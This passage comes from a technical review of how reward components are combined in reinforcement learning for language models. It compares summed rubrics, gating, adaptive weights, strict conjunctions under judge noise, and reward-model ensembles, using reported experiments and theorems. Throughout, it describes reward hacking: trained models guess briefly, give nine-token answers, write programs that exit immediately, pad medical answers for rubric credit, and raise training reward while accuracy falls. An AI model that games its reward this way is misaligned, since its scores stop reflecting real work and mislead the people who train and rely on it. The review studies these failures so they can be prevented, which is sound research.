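|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Sum of all criteria | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Sum with new weights | 25.3 | 32.0 |
| Sum with shorter answers | 27.1 | 30.4 |
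| Original wording, grouped, all must hold | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Original wording, one holistic score | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| ProRubric without failure clauses | 34.5 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric with partial credit per group | 36.3 | 35.1 |
| ProRubric with a single group | 36.9 | 33.5 |

Grouping the criteria without rewording them recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness. Halving the length limit made answers 42% shorter but recovered almost none of it. Changing the weights in the sum had no benefit either, even though the new weights tripled the weight of critical criteria, removed credit for formatting and duplicates, and penalised needless tests. This was only one set of weights, so it doesn't prove that every weighted sum would fail.

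Weights are also hard to set when a judge gives graded scores. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) shows that even when a judge correctly distinguishes satisfied from unsatisfied criteria, the gap between its scores for the two can differ from one criterion to the next. Equal weights then produce unequal gains, which is another form of the unit factor.

The table only weakly supports a strict AND. Giving each group of criteria partial credit on a four-level scale did as well as requiring every criterion in the group to be met. So did the holistic score, where the judge reads the whole checklist and rates the answer from 1 to 10 with no explicit conjunction. The researchers therefore don't claim that a hard conjunction is better. None of the successful versions has the judge score each criterion separately and add up the scores.

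They also produced higher coverage than the summed reward did, even though coverage is itself a weighted sum. So the advantage doesn't come from choosing a test that resembles the conjunctive reward, though it may in *AdvancedIF*.

No reward in the table brought appropriateness back to the original model's level. ProRubric still adds up its groups, so extra material still raises the reward, and answers from the model trained with it averaged 9,800 characters, compared with 3,000 for the original model. Appropriateness also fell in a larger model, Qwen3-8B, from 62.5 to 29.5 with the sum, 45.8 with ProRubric, and 47.6 with the holistic score.

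A KL penalty narrowed the gap by limiting how much the model changed. With a strong penalty, appropriateness was 53.6 under ProRubric and 49.3 under the sum, but both models had learned little, with coverage of 28.4. The choice of rule mattered most with a penalty a quarter as strong, where ProRubric scored 48.0 for appropriateness and 30.5 for coverage, while the sum scored 27.9 and 27.7.

In medicine, imitating good answers worked better than training with any of these rewards. The researchers fine-tuned the original model on example answers, each the best of six by rubric score. Appropriateness rose to 66.3, and the HealthBench score roughly matched ProRubric's. Using the rubrics to select answers evidently avoided the damage that came from optimising against them. Fine-tuning worsened some results elsewhere, including a 12-point drop for the larger model on a difficult science test.

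### How far the medical result extends

The ranking of the better methods depends on the judge. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the language model that produced the scores above, agreed with physicians nearly as well as physicians agreed with one another. It had also written ProRubric's groups, but using another model to write them changed appropriateness by less than two points. The table shows two other judges' scores for answers from the same trained models.

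| Reward used in training | GPT-5.6-luna | Doubao-lite |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 33.7 | 78.0 |
| Sum of all criteria | 14.4 | 69.8 |
| Original wording, grouped, all must hold | 22.4 | 73.9 |
| Original wording, one holistic score | 21.6 | 77.8 |
| ProRubric | 20.3 | 75.9 |
| ProRubric with partial credit per group | 20.1 | 78.7 |

All three judges ranked the sum last. They disagreed about which alternative was best, and Doubao-lite, which is from the same family as the training judge, scored the partial-credit version slightly above the original model. Judges that compared whole answers without a rubric also disagreed. Leaving out ties, GPT-5.6-luna preferred the original model to ProRubric 80% of the time, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro did so 33% of the time.

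Results in other fields were less dramatic. The researchers scored 200 prompts per field on four general criteria, such as answering the main request first and leaving out unnecessary material.

| Field | Change after training on the sum | Change after training on ProRubric |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | −28.9 | −15.6 |
| Science | −11.2 | −3.7 |
| Dialogue | −7.1 | −0.3 |
| Writing | +16.0 | +24.3 |

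They attribute much of this to what the checklists reward. Many medical criteria only require an answer to mention something, while the science criteria require derivations, and naming a derivation isn't enough to satisfy them. In science, changing the combination rule without rewriting the criteria recovered at most 3.2 points, while ProRubric's rewritten groups recovered 7.5, so the wording mattered there as well as the rule.

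A sum can also be the right choice. On ResearchQA, which rewards broad coverage of the scientific literature, the smaller model scored 62.9 with the sum and 61.1 with ProRubric. A reader who wants a list of every method in a field loses something if the answer omits one, but the other entries are still useful.

### Missing criteria or the wrong rule?

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) had already reported a similar reversal in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* and explained it differently. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on summed medical and science rubrics and compared the training judge with a panel of three stronger models, which let them separate mistakes in applying a rubric from faults in the rubric itself.

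With a weak judge, many of the gains were false. In medicine, the panel unanimously rejected 39% of newly credited criteria early in training and 65% later. With a strong judge, the share stayed between 15% and 21%. In about a third of all false credits, the criterion had two requirements and the judge accepted an answer that met only one. The same mistake could affect grouped criteria.

The reversal occurred even with the strong judge. The panel preferred the trained model's medical answers on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubric, but preferred the original model's on 78.4% when it did not. On a seven-point scale, the trained model gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness.

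Mahmoud and colleagues suspect the rubrics leave out too much of what makes an answer bad. Criteria that require something to be present carried 90.2% of the weight, and those that check for errors or forbid something carried 8.6%. During training, the share of presence criteria met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share for the others fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. At these weights, the improvement adds roughly 13 points to a 100-point reward and the decline removes about 0.2.

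The researchers acknowledge that this evidence is correlational. They did not test whether rebalancing the rubrics or adding the missing criteria would stop the damage. They also used the same summed reward throughout, so they could not tell how much of the damage came from summing the criteria.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* reports both tests. Changing only the combination rule raised appropriateness, which the paper presents as evidence that the rule is to blame. But the plain sum also improved when every checklist gained one criterion, which requires the answer to address the question, stay in scope and suit the person asking. Appropriateness rose from 26.0 to 34.2, almost as much as it did from grouping the original criteria. Adding the same criterion to ProRubric gave 43.1, and adding it to the holistic score gave 44.1.

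Both explanations therefore seem partly right, and the two remedies work better together. The size of the gain from the new criterion is hard to interpret, because the criterion measures nearly the same thing as the physicians' criteria used in the test. The researchers left it out of their method for that reason. It also carried a large weight, between a sixth and a third of the total. Still, no combination rule can respond to a fault that none of its components measures, as Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem about omitted attributes suggests.

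### Criteria that depend on one another

A sum can also reward a criterion that has no value on its own. A medical answer may cite evidence in the right format but get the facts wrong, and a summed rubric still gives it credit for the citation. Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating False Credit Propagation*, call this false credit propagation. Penalties can have the same problem, since an answer that gives no clinical advice shouldn't lose points for omitting a medical disclaimer.

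Their method, GEAR, keeps the weighted sum but first discounts each criterion whose prerequisites are in doubt. A language model reads the rubric before training and marks which criteria depend on which. If the judge gives a criterion a score of p and its prerequisite has a score of q, the criterion counts as

p × (q + (1 − q)·λ)

where λ is the share of credit that survives if the prerequisite fails. Lv and colleagues set λ to 0.6 for weak prerequisites, 0.2 for strong ones and 0 for conditions that decide whether a criterion applies at all. If the use of evidence scores 0.9 but the facts score only 0.1, and the dependence is strong, the credit for evidence falls from 0.9 to 0.25. A criterion with several prerequisites gets one such discount for each.

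The experiments compared GEAR with an ordinary sum and with hard gating, which removes all credit when a prerequisite fails. All three versions used the same models, data and judges. The scores are averages over benchmarks in medicine, writing and law.

| Model | Ordinary sum | Hard gating | GEAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 66.4 | 64.0 | 72.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 66.6 | 64.1 | 73.9 |

Hard gating did worse than ignoring the dependencies. Lv and colleagues suggest that it removes deserved credit when the judge is unsure or mistaken. In 300 human-labelled cases, hard gating kept 23% of the credit for criteria whose prerequisites were met, while GEAR kept 65%. Together with the partial-credit result for ProRubric, this favours soft conjunctions over strict ones.

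The gain depended on having the right relationships between criteria. On the medical benchmark, linking criteria at random scored 55.8, slightly below the ordinary sum's 56.7, while the full method scored 62.9. Two people checked 180 of the links and found 92% valid, but they did not look for links the language model had missed.

Part of the problem is how people write rubrics. Lv and colleagues rewrote each dependent criterion to include its condition, so that "uses evidence" became, in effect, "uses evidence and has the facts right", and then trained on an ordinary sum of the rewritten criteria. This raised the average across both models from 66.5 to 70.2, compared with 73.3 for GEAR. A designer can therefore get about half of GEAR's improvement by rewriting the rubric while still using a sum.

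## Which rules hold up when one component is much easier to earn?

Reward components often differ in difficulty. A language model can learn to keep its answers short early in training, while learning to get them right may take the whole run. Economists study a similar problem in pay, where an employer wants two tasks done and only the worker knows which one takes less effort. A similar problem arises in the U.S. News ranking of American law schools, a published weighted sum, because schools have looked for easy ways to raise their scores. *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision* (Ederer, Holden and Meyer, 2018) mentions schools that cut full-time student numbers to lift the median test score, and others that created jobs for their own graduates to improve the employment figures.

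### Two remedies from the economics of pay

One remedy is to give large rewards only for success on several tasks at once. In *Adverse Specialization*, MacDonald and Marx (2001) conclude that this scheme is best when tasks compete for a worker's effort but are worth more to the employer together than apart. It leads the worker to treat the tasks as complements too.

Suppose a worker has 10 units of effort, and each unit adds 9 percentage points to the chance of success on an easy task or 4 points on a hard one. If every success pays 1, the worker puts all ten units into the easy task. If only joint success pays, and the two successes are independent, the expected pay for x units on the easy task and y on the hard one is

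0.09x × 0.04y

The product is highest at 5 units each, because the difference in difficulty cancels as a unit factor would. But the worker gets paid only 9% of the time, compared with 90% for the easy task alone. A worker who understands the scheme can plan for that, whereas a model that learns by trial and error first has to succeed at both tasks by chance.

The other remedy is to hide the weights. Jeremy Bentham recommended something similar for civil service examinations in 1830, because candidates who don't know what the examiners will ask have to study everything. In Ederer, Holden and Meyer's model, effort e on the easier task and h on the harder one cost the worker ½(e + λh)², where λ is above 1. Which task is easier varies by worker, and the employer can't tell which it is for any given worker. Under a fixed weighted sum, a worker puts all their effort into one task unless the harder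 task pays exactly λ times as much, in which case they are indifferent between splits.

Letting workers choose from a menu of contracts doesn't solve this, because a contract that pays extra for the second task, meant for people who find it hard, is even more attractive to people who find it easy. Ederer and colleagues proved that no menu of fixed weighted sums gets both kinds of worker to put effort into both tasks.

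They propose a coin toss instead to decide which task earns the full rate β and which earns a lower rate. The worker has to divide effort between the tasks without knowing which is which, so a risk-averse worker has a reason to do some of both. If the lower rate is zero, λ is 1.5 and β is 5, a strongly risk-averse worker, with a risk-aversion coefficient of 1, puts 0.85 units into the easier task and 0.77 into the harder one. At a coefficient of 0.1 the split is 1.29 and 0.48, and below about 0.04 the worker ignores the harder task. With these settings, the worker behaves as if pay depended on a soft minimum of the two results, and greater risk aversion makes that minimum stricter.

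Hiding the weights therefore doesn't help with a standard reinforcement learning agent, which is indifferent to risk and treats random weights the same as their averages. Ederer and colleagues add that random weights wouldn't balance effort in MacDonald and Marx's model even if the worker were risk-averse, because each task in that model either succeeds or fails, and effort changes only the chance of success. Many rewards for language models are also pass-or-fail.

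Their results also favour fixed weights when the employer knows which task the worker finds easier, since the worker then needs no compensation for the extra risk. Reward designers are often in this position, because they can usually guess that a model will find brevity easier than correctness. Their problem is how to use that knowledge.

### When a guess earns more than a solution

*Multi-Reward Hacking* analyses a model that can earn two pass-or-fail rewards, one for a hard component such as correctness and one for an easy component such as brevity. The model can behave in three ways on a given prompt.

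| Behaviour | Chance of being correct | Chance of being brief |
|---|---|---|
| Achieve neither | 0 | 0 |
| Guess briefly | η | 1 |
| Work out the answer | η + (1 − η)ρ | η |

The chance that an answer is both correct and brief is η, whether the model guesses or works out the answer. If a worked-out answer isn't both, it is still correct with probability ρ. When η is 0.1 and ρ is 0.9, a guess is correct 10% of the time and earns 1.1 on average under an equally weighted sum, while a worked-out answer is correct 91% of the time but earns 1.01 on average.

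Guessing earns a higher average reward than working out the answer, by (1 − η)(1 − ρ) times the reward for a single success, unless η or ρ is exactly 1. The paper's first theorem shows that a model trained with GRPO ends up guessing every time, wherever it starts, under any rule that treats the two components alike, never lowers the reward for a further success, and gives more reward for one success than for none. The proof follows the average training update and ignores random variation between batches. In one calculation, the model began by working out 45% of its answers and guessing 5%. It worked out a larger share at first, but guessing later became dominant.

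Functions with diminishing returns, such as a square root or log-sigmoid, don't help when the components are pass-or-fail, because they only replace each component's two values with two others. If the designer applies the same function to both components and adds the results, the total is a shifted and rescaled version of the plain sum, and GRPO's standardisation removes the shift and the scale. In the experiments, a log-sigmoid reward included as a check matched the sum's results apart from random variation.

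Whether guessing is a failure depends on the true exchange rate between brevity and correctness. If brevity is worth a fraction v of correctness, working out the answer is better only when ρ is greater than v. When ρ is 0.9, guessing is justified only if brevity is worth more than 90% of correctness, but on a problem so hard that ρ is 0.05, more than 5% is enough.

### What GRPO learns from a group of eight

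The proposed remedy, Trust-Anchored Gating (TAG), makes credit for the easy component depend on success at the hard one, which it calls the anchor. With correctness as the anchor, the reward is

correct × (1 + λ·brief)/(1 + λ)

where "correct" and "brief" are each 0 or 1, and λ (unrelated to the worker's cost) sets the bonus for brevity. At λ = 1, a wrong answer earns 0, a long correct one earns ½ and a brief correct one earns 1. Like MacDonald and Marx's scheme, this keeps the largest reward for joint success, but it also pays something for the hard component alone. A second theorem shows that TAG leads the model to work out its answers from any starting point, provided that ρ is above zero and η below 1.

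The minimum gives a reward of 1 to an answer that is both correct and brief, and 0 to any other answer. The first theorem does not apply to it because an answer that is only correct or only brief gets the same reward as one that is neither. But the minimum has no guarantee like TAG's, because guessing and working are equally likely to produce a correct and brief answer, so the model has no incentive to work rather than guess.

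Two groups of eight answers show how the rules differ. In the first, seven answers are long and wrong and one is brief and wrong. In the second, seven are brief and wrong and one is long and correct. For each group, the table gives the standardised score, or advantage, of the answer that differs from the other seven. A positive advantage makes similar answers more likely.

| Rule | Advantage of the brief wrong answer | Advantage of the long correct answer |
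|---|---|---|
| Equally weighted sum | +2.65 | 0 |
| Weights of 0.9 for correctness and 0.1 for brevity | +2.65 | +2.65 |
| Each component standardised, then added | +2.65 | 0 |
| Minimum | 0 | 0 |
| Gating | 0 | +2.65 |

Only gating gives credit to a long correct answer and none to a brief wrong one. Taking the minimum also gives the brief wrong answer no credit, but the model learns nothing from the long correct one.

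The second row shows why a small weight may not protect correctness. With a weight of 0.1 on brevity, one answer in the first group earns 0.1 and the other seven earn nothing. The mean reward is 0.0125 and the standard deviation is about 0.033, so the brief answer's advantage is 0.0875/0.033, or 2.65. With a weight of 0.001, the rewards, mean and standard deviation are all a hundred times smaller, so the advantage is still 2.65. In general, if K answers out of n earn the same reward and the rest earn nothing, each of those K gets an advantage of √((n − K)/K), whatever the size of the reward.

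The weight matters once a group also contains a correct answer. In a group with one long correct answer, one brief wrong answer and six that are neither correct nor brief, weighting correctness at 0.9 and brevity at 0.1 gives the correct answer +2.63 and the brief one −0.08. On hard problems, though, most groups contain no correct answer. The researchers calculated how small brevity's weight must be when no answer can be both correct and brief. If ρ is 0.9, any weight below correctness's is safe. If ρ is 0.5, brevity's weight must be below 52% or 29% of correctness's, depending on how the model starts. If ρ is 0.3 and the model mostly guesses at first, even 0.1% was too much. A training set mixes all these kinds of problems, so no single weight suits them all.

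Dividing by the standard deviation causes this problem. Dr. GRPO, a variant that subtracts the group's mean but doesn't divide, keeps small weights small. In the same model, it favours working out the answer whenever brevity's relative weight is below ρ. The experiments tested Dr. GRPO only with equal weights, so they don't show how well it would work with a small one.

### Mathematics with a reward for brevity

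The main experiments trained two small open models, Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B, on hard mathematics problems with a limit of 512 tokens (word pieces) per answer. The easy component rewarded answers under 200 tokens in one setting and, to imitate a faulty grader, any negative final answer in the other. Only about 5% of the problems have negative solutions. The table shows pass@4, the share of held-out problems that the model solved in at least one of four sampled answers.

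| Reward used in training | Brevity, 1.7B | Brevity, 4B | Negative answers, 1.7B | Negative answers, 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness alone | 0.481 | 0.634 | 0.481 | 0.634 |
| Equally weighted sum | 0.138 | 0.220 | 0.026 | 0.041 |
| Weights of 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.202 | 0.213 | 0.040 | 0.616 |
| Minimum | 0.142 | 0.219 | 0.387 | 0.051 |
| Standardised components (MO-GRPO) | 0.151 | 0.217 | 0.033 | 0.021 |
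| Constraint on the easy component | 0.140 | 0.222 | 0.035 | 0.040 |
| Gating (TAG) | 0.453 | 0.581 | 0.494 | 0.632 |

With the brevity reward, the 4B model gave bare answers of about nine tokens under every combined rule except gating. With gating, its pass@4 was 5 points lower than with training on correctness alone, but its answers averaged 175 tokens instead of 310.

After training with the minimum, 20.5% of the 4B model's answers were both correct and brief, compared with 33.2% after training with gating. The minimum rewards exactly this combination, so training with it missed a policy that would have scored higher on it. Only 0.3% of the original model's answers were both correct and brief, which left very little to learn from, and lucky short guesses were probably the easiest way to earn some reward. Gating also rewards long correct solutions, so the model could learn to solve the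 problems and shorten its work.

The minimum had mixed results on the negative-answer task. It rewards only correct negative answers, which are possible on about one problem in twenty. The 1.7B model rarely gave negative answers but stalled at 0.387. The 4B model learned to answer negatively 76% of the time and fell to 0.051. Two Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters fell from above 0.9 with correctness alone to 0.083 and 0.235.

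Weights of 0.9 and 0.1 preserved the accuracy of the 4B Qwen model but ruined that of the 1.7B model, so testing them only on the larger model would not have revealed the problem. The researchers also tried other weights for negative answers on the 1.7B model, from 0.1 to 0.5. With all of them, nearly every answer ended up negative, and a smaller weight only delayed this.

The constrained version lowered brevity's weight once it met its target of at least half the answers being brief. The weight reached zero within about twenty steps, after which the model trained on correctness alone, yet the 4B model still finished at 0.222. Removing the bad incentive therefore doesn't necessarily undo what the model has learned from it. Adding a KL penalty to the sum didn't help either, because a weak penalty didn't stop the collapse and a strong one kept the model from learning much.

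Similar failures occurred on programming tasks. The easy component rewarded short running times, and under the sum the 4B model wrote fast but incorrect programs. Its pass@4 was 0.350, compared with 0.595 under gating and 0.593 with correctness alone. When the reward required a running time too short for any correct program, the sum led to programs that exited immediately. Pass@4 fell to 0.108, compared with 0.585 under gating.

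The sum lowered accuracy less in some other settings. When the brevity reward was added, a 30-billion-parameter model got 57.9% of its answers right under the sum and 66.3% under gating, compared with 70.8% with correctness alone. On Llama-3.1-8B, which had to stay under 128 tokens to earn the brevity reward, the sum and the minimum kept accuracy between 55% and 62%, close to gating's 62.7%. That model learned to reason within the limit instead of guessing. All three rules, including gating, were still well below the 76.6% it reached with correctness alone.

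Gating still contains a weight, λ, but its value had little effect on accuracy. On the 1.7B model, accuracy stayed between 25.4% and 28.2% as λ varied from 0.25 to 4, compared with 31.0% for correctness alone and 11.9% for the sum.

### Repairs that keep the sum

MO-GRPO and GDPO both standardise the components before adding them, and GDPO then normalises the totals again. Standardising removes the effect of the components' units, but not the effect of a difference in difficulty. In the group with one long correct answer and seven brief wrong ones, the correct answer gets +2.65 for correctness and −2.65 for brevity, so it earns no credit for solving the problem. GDPO's second normalisation can't change this, because every answer in that group has a total of zero.

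The first theorem doesn't cover MO-GRPO, which does better than the plain sum in some cases. With ρ at 0.9 and groups of eight, it can keep a model that mostly works out its answers from drifting into guessing if η is above about 0.18. But it failed in every experimental setting where the researchers tried it. They did not test GDPO.

Adaptive weights are meant to stop an easy component from dominating after the model has mastered it. *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (Yuan, Fan and colleagues, 2026) first documented the problem on mathematics, using an equally weighted sum of accuracy, format and length control, each scored from 0 to 1. Between training steps 35 and 40, the total reward rose from 1.445 to 1.973 while accuracy fell from 0.258 to 0.090. Format and length together rose from 1.19 to 1.88, out of a possible 2.

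Their method, AMRP (adaptive multi-reward projection), recalculates the weights every few steps. A component gets more weight if its average score is below the others', if its scores vary a lot relative to their average, or if it has stopped improving. The method multiplies these three factors and rescales the results so that the weights average 1. The first factor is

ln(1 + exp(s × (average of all components − this component's average)))

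where s sets how strongly the weights respond. At step 40, with s = 5 and equal scores for format and length, this factor alone would give accuracy a weight of 2.6 and the other two 0.2 each.

The table shows results for Qwen3-4B-Instruct, averaged over three sets of mathematics problems. DRBO is an earlier adaptive method, and the version shown here uses only recent progress.

| Training | Accuracy | Format | Length control | Average of the three |
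|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 55.9 | 25.6 | 56.4 | 46.0 |
| Fixed equal weights | 37.5 | 94.4 | 94.2 | 75.4 |
| DRBO | 51.1 | 95.6 | 95.5 | 80.7 |
| AMRP | 60.7 | 70.2 | 69.3 | 66.8 |

AMRP was the only one of these methods that improved on the original model's accuracy. It had the lowest average of the three trained models, though, so someone who valued the components equally would prefer the fixed weights. AMRP looks better because most people care more about right answers than tidy ones, but its formula doesn't include that preference. It favours whichever component is lagging, which here was accuracy.

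Other results involved less of a trade-off. On ASQA, a test of long answers with citations, AMRP raised correctness from 58.8 to 63.9 and citation quality from 82.8 to 89.6, compared with fixed weights. AMRP compares the components' averages directly, so the components must be on comparable scales. It also applies the same weights to every group. If one answer in a group of eight has the right format and the others earn nothing, that answer still gets an advantage of 2.65 under GRPO. Yuan and colleagues did not compare AMRP with gating.

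### A search agent that looked diligent

Verma's (2026) book *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training: What Broke & Why* describes a similar failure outside a controlled experiment. Verma trained a 4-billion-parameter agent to answer questions by searching a collection of documents. Its reward was the five-term sum introduced at the start. The correctness term was an F1 score from 0 to 1, which gives partial credit for overlap with the right answer. The grounding term rewarded answers supported by the retrieved text, and the other three penalised wasteful or malformed searches.

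After 500 training steps, the agent answered about 26.8% of held-out questions exactly right. By step 1,000, its training reward had risen to about 0.50, but the share of exact answers had fallen to 19.9%. The run collapsed at step 1,302. Verma suspected the length limit was cutting answers off and doubled it, but the run collapsed again at step 1,416. The size of the fall in exact answers is uncertain, because Verma compared versions of the agent on only about 36 questions per dataset and later found this too few to rank them reliably.

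Verma's solution also makes the other terms depend on correctness, but the gate opens gradually:

F1 + F1·σ(F1)·(support − penalties)

A wrong answer gets no credit for looking well supported, because the other terms drop out when F1 is zero. They count at 31% of their full value when F1 is 0.5 and at 73% when it is 1. The penalties also drop out at zero, so a wrong answer after twelve searches scores the same as a wrong answer after one. If the term in brackets falls below about −1.37, a perfect answer earns less than a wrong one, so the designer has to keep the penalties small.

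Removing parts of this reward partly supported the design. Without the gate, the agent kept training but did worse. With correctness alone, it made far too many searches and had collapsed by about step 600. In the mathematics experiments, by contrast, correctness alone was the most accurate option or close to it. The support and penalty terms may therefore help in a task with many steps, as long as the agent can't earn them with wrong answers. Verma also began removing these terms one at a time, but most of those runs were unfinished. Verma tried GDPO too, and it is among the book's failed ideas.

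### Someone has to say which component comes first

Gating requires an order of priority instead of relative weights. The designer doesn't need to know how much brevity is worth, only that it is worth nothing in a wrong answer. But gating can do more harm than the sum if the designer chooses the wrong anchor, the component that must be earned before the other counts. If brevity is the anchor, a brief wrong answer earns ½ and a long correct one earns 0, whereas the sum gives both the same reward.

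TAG includes a test that chooses the anchor automatically. It trains a copy of the model on each component alone for 300 steps, then measures how far each copy has moved from the original, using KL divergence per token on the copy's own answers. The component that moved the model least becomes the anchor. The idea is that a reward with a shortcut pushes the model into behaviour the original almost never shows, such as replying to every problem with a bare number. In mathematics, the easy components moved the Qwen models 2.8 to 23 times as far as correctness did, and in programming 12 to 21 times as far, so the test chose correctness every time.

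The test measures how unusual the rewarded behaviour is, which may have little to do with its importance. A reward for politeness would hardly change a model that is already polite, so the test could select politeness over correctness. *Multi-Reward Hacking* acknowledges that a small change doesn't guarantee agreement with what people want. A designer doesn't need the test if they already know that correctness comes first, and otherwise shouldn't rely on it alone.

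The experiments also checked the anchor exactly, using either a known solution or program tests. Lv and colleagues used judge models instead and found that hard gating did worse than a plain sum.

Some pairs of components have no obvious order. Suppose a designer gates helpfulness on safety with λ = 1. A bare refusal then earns ½, a safe and helpful answer earns 1, and dangerous instructions earn 0. If the designer gates safety on helpfulness instead, the dangerous instructions earn ½ and the refusal earns 0. The first order is clearly better for requests about weapons. But for a harmless question that sounds alarming, that order still gives a refusal half the full reward, and a designer may not want to give either component absolute priority. TAG does not resolve such cases, and its developers leave rewards with several equally important components to future work.

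## What do conjunctive rules lose to noise, missing signal and averaging?

When no component can serve as the anchor, a designer may want a rule that requires a good score on every one. Most of the calculations so far assumed accurate scores, but real judges make mistakes. Under a strict conjunction, one mistake can cancel the reward for a perfect answer.

### Noise when every criterion must pass

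Suppose a judge model checks ten criteria and gets each one right 95% of the time, independently of the others. A perfect answer then passes all ten with a probability of 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. To raise this to 95%, the judge would have to be right about each criterion 99.5% of the time.

In return, the strict rule seldom rewards a flawed answer. An answer that fails one criterion is scored as passing all ten only about 3% of the time. The table compares such an answer with a perfect one.

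| Rule | Perfect answer scores higher | Tie | Flawed answer scores higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten must pass | 58% | 41% | 1% |
| Number of criteria passed | 70% | 23% | 7% |

The strict rule gets fewer comparisons backwards but produces far more ties, which give the model no information about which answer was better. With weaker answers, almost every comparison is a tie. An answer that fails four criteria and one that fails five nearly always both score zero, while counting the criteria met separates them about as well as it separates stronger answers.

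This kind of noise is probably one reason hard gating performed poorly in the experiments by Lv and colleagues, which used a small model, Qwen3-8B, as the judge.

One remedy is to limit how much of the reward a single wrong verdict can remove, as *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* does by grouping criteria. With 32 criteria and the same 95% judge, a perfect answer passes a single AND 19% of the time. If the designer splits the criteria into four equal groups, each with its own AND, the same answer earns 66% of the full reward on average, because it loses only one group's share when one verdict is wrong.

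The rule in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) allows one partial score on an essential criterion. An answer earns nothing if it fails any essential criterion or only partly meets two or more of them. Otherwise it earns a weighted sum. If all ten criteria are essential and the judge's mistakes on a perfect answer are always partial scores, the answer avoids a zero 91% of the time, compared with 60% without the tolerance. If the mistakes are outright failures, the tolerance doesn't help.

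Noise also distorts a minimum of graded scores. Suppose the judge's reading of each of three components equals the true score plus an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. If the true scores are equal, the lowest reading is on average 0.85 below them. The shortfall is smaller when the true scores differ, so it can change which answer ranks higher. An answer with true scores of 5, 5 and 5 gets an average minimum of 4.15, while one with 4.5, 9 and 9 gets 4.5, because an error hardly ever brings a 9 down that far. The lopsided answer therefore scores higher on average, although its worst component is lower. Averaging four independent readings of each component before taking the minimum halves the balanced answer's shortfall to 0.42, which puts it ahead again.

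Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, treat the verdicts as evidence about one underlying quality, q. They use a two-parameter model of the kind that examiners use to analyse test questions. In its standard form, an answer passes a criterion with probability

σ(a(q − b))

where b is the criterion's difficulty and a measures how sharply it separates better answers from worse ones. One unexpected failure then lowers the estimate of q without reducing it to nothing. On hard and very hard criteria in medicine and science, their method scored 2.8 to 5.6 points above ordinary GRPO.

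In this model, the sum of a over the criteria passed contains all the information about q in the verdicts. Correcting for noise therefore also produces a weighted sum, but the weights measure how informative each criterion is rather than how much it matters. An important criterion that the judge assesses badly gets a small weight. The method also assumes that a better answer is more likely to pass each criterion, which may not hold when components conflict.

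### Several estimates of the same reward

A designer can also take a minimum to guard against measurement error rather than neglect of a component. To do this, the designer trains several reward models, called an ensemble, to estimate the same component and uses the lowest estimate in case the others are too high.

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained five small reward models on the same data with different random seeds. They used a much larger reward model's scores as the true reward, in place of human judgement, and in some tests mislabelled a quarter of its preferences to imitate disagreement between annotators. They sampled up to 12,500 answers per prompt and kept the one with the highest score. With the noisy labels, ensembles raised the true reward by up to about 75% compared with a single model. Scoring answers by the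 minimum of the five models' scores, or by their mean minus a penalty for disagreement, kept the true reward from falling as they sampled more answers, but the plain mean did not.

In reinforcement learning, the two cautious rules also needed a small KL penalty to prevent the decline. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large, and performance suffered. Coste and colleagues also warn that the minimum can be too conservative.

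Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, got less encouraging results with human preference data. Taking the minimum of an ensemble's scores did worse overall than taking the mean, which was usually the best method or close to it. They pretrained five language models from scratch and fine-tuned each five times, which gave 25 reward models for each task and model size. When they used a single reward model to pick the best of several summaries, its choice beat the original model's summary 85.3% of the time. Averaging the scores of five reward models with the same pretraining raised this to 87.3%, and averaging five with separate pretraining raised it to 90%.

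Taking the minimum also raised the zero-point problem, because each reward model's zero is arbitrary and the lowest score may come from the model with the lowest zero. To address this, Eisenstein and colleagues added a training term that pulls the sum of the two scores in each preference pair towards zero.

Even separate pretraining did not remove errors that all five reward models shared. In training for helpfulness, the share of answers formatted as lists rose from about 8% in the preference data to roughly 50%. In one summarisation task, the outputs doubled in length. Every reward model favoured these changes, so taking the mean or minimum of their scores could not correct them. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that reward models extrapolate in the same wrong direction once training has moved the answers far from the preference data.

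*Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) still recommends taking the minimum, but over several scoring layers that share one network. This saves a lot of computation, but the estimates have even more in common than those of reward models that share only their pretraining.

Work from 2026 explains how little a larger ensemble can add. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, use a standard formula for the number of independent judges that J equally noisy judges are worth:

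J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ)

where ρ is the average correlation between their errors. If ρ is 0.5, five judges are worth 1.7 independent ones, and no number of judges is worth more than 2. In one of their tests, four real reward models were worth about 1.5.

The judges' scores alone provably can't reveal an error that all the judges share. If every judge overrates long answers by the same amount, the scores look the same as they would if long answers were better. Detecting the error requires comparing the scores with outside evidence, such as a program test or a human check.

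In a small experiment, five judges scored 32 answers to each of 120 mathematics problems. The answer with the highest minimum score was correct for 10.8% of problems, the answer with the highest mean score for 10.0%, and the best single judge's top choice for 7.5%. The differences from the mean were within the margin of error. The model that wrote the answers was right only about 3% of the time, so this is weak evidence that the rules perform equally well elsewhere.

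*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) proves a matching result for training. As an ensemble grows, averaging removes the reward models' independent errors but not their shared bias, and the trained model approaches the one that this bias would produce. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) reports a similar effect in a model rewarded with the average verdict of four language models. Its accuracy on mathematics problems rose at first, then fell while the reward kept rising.

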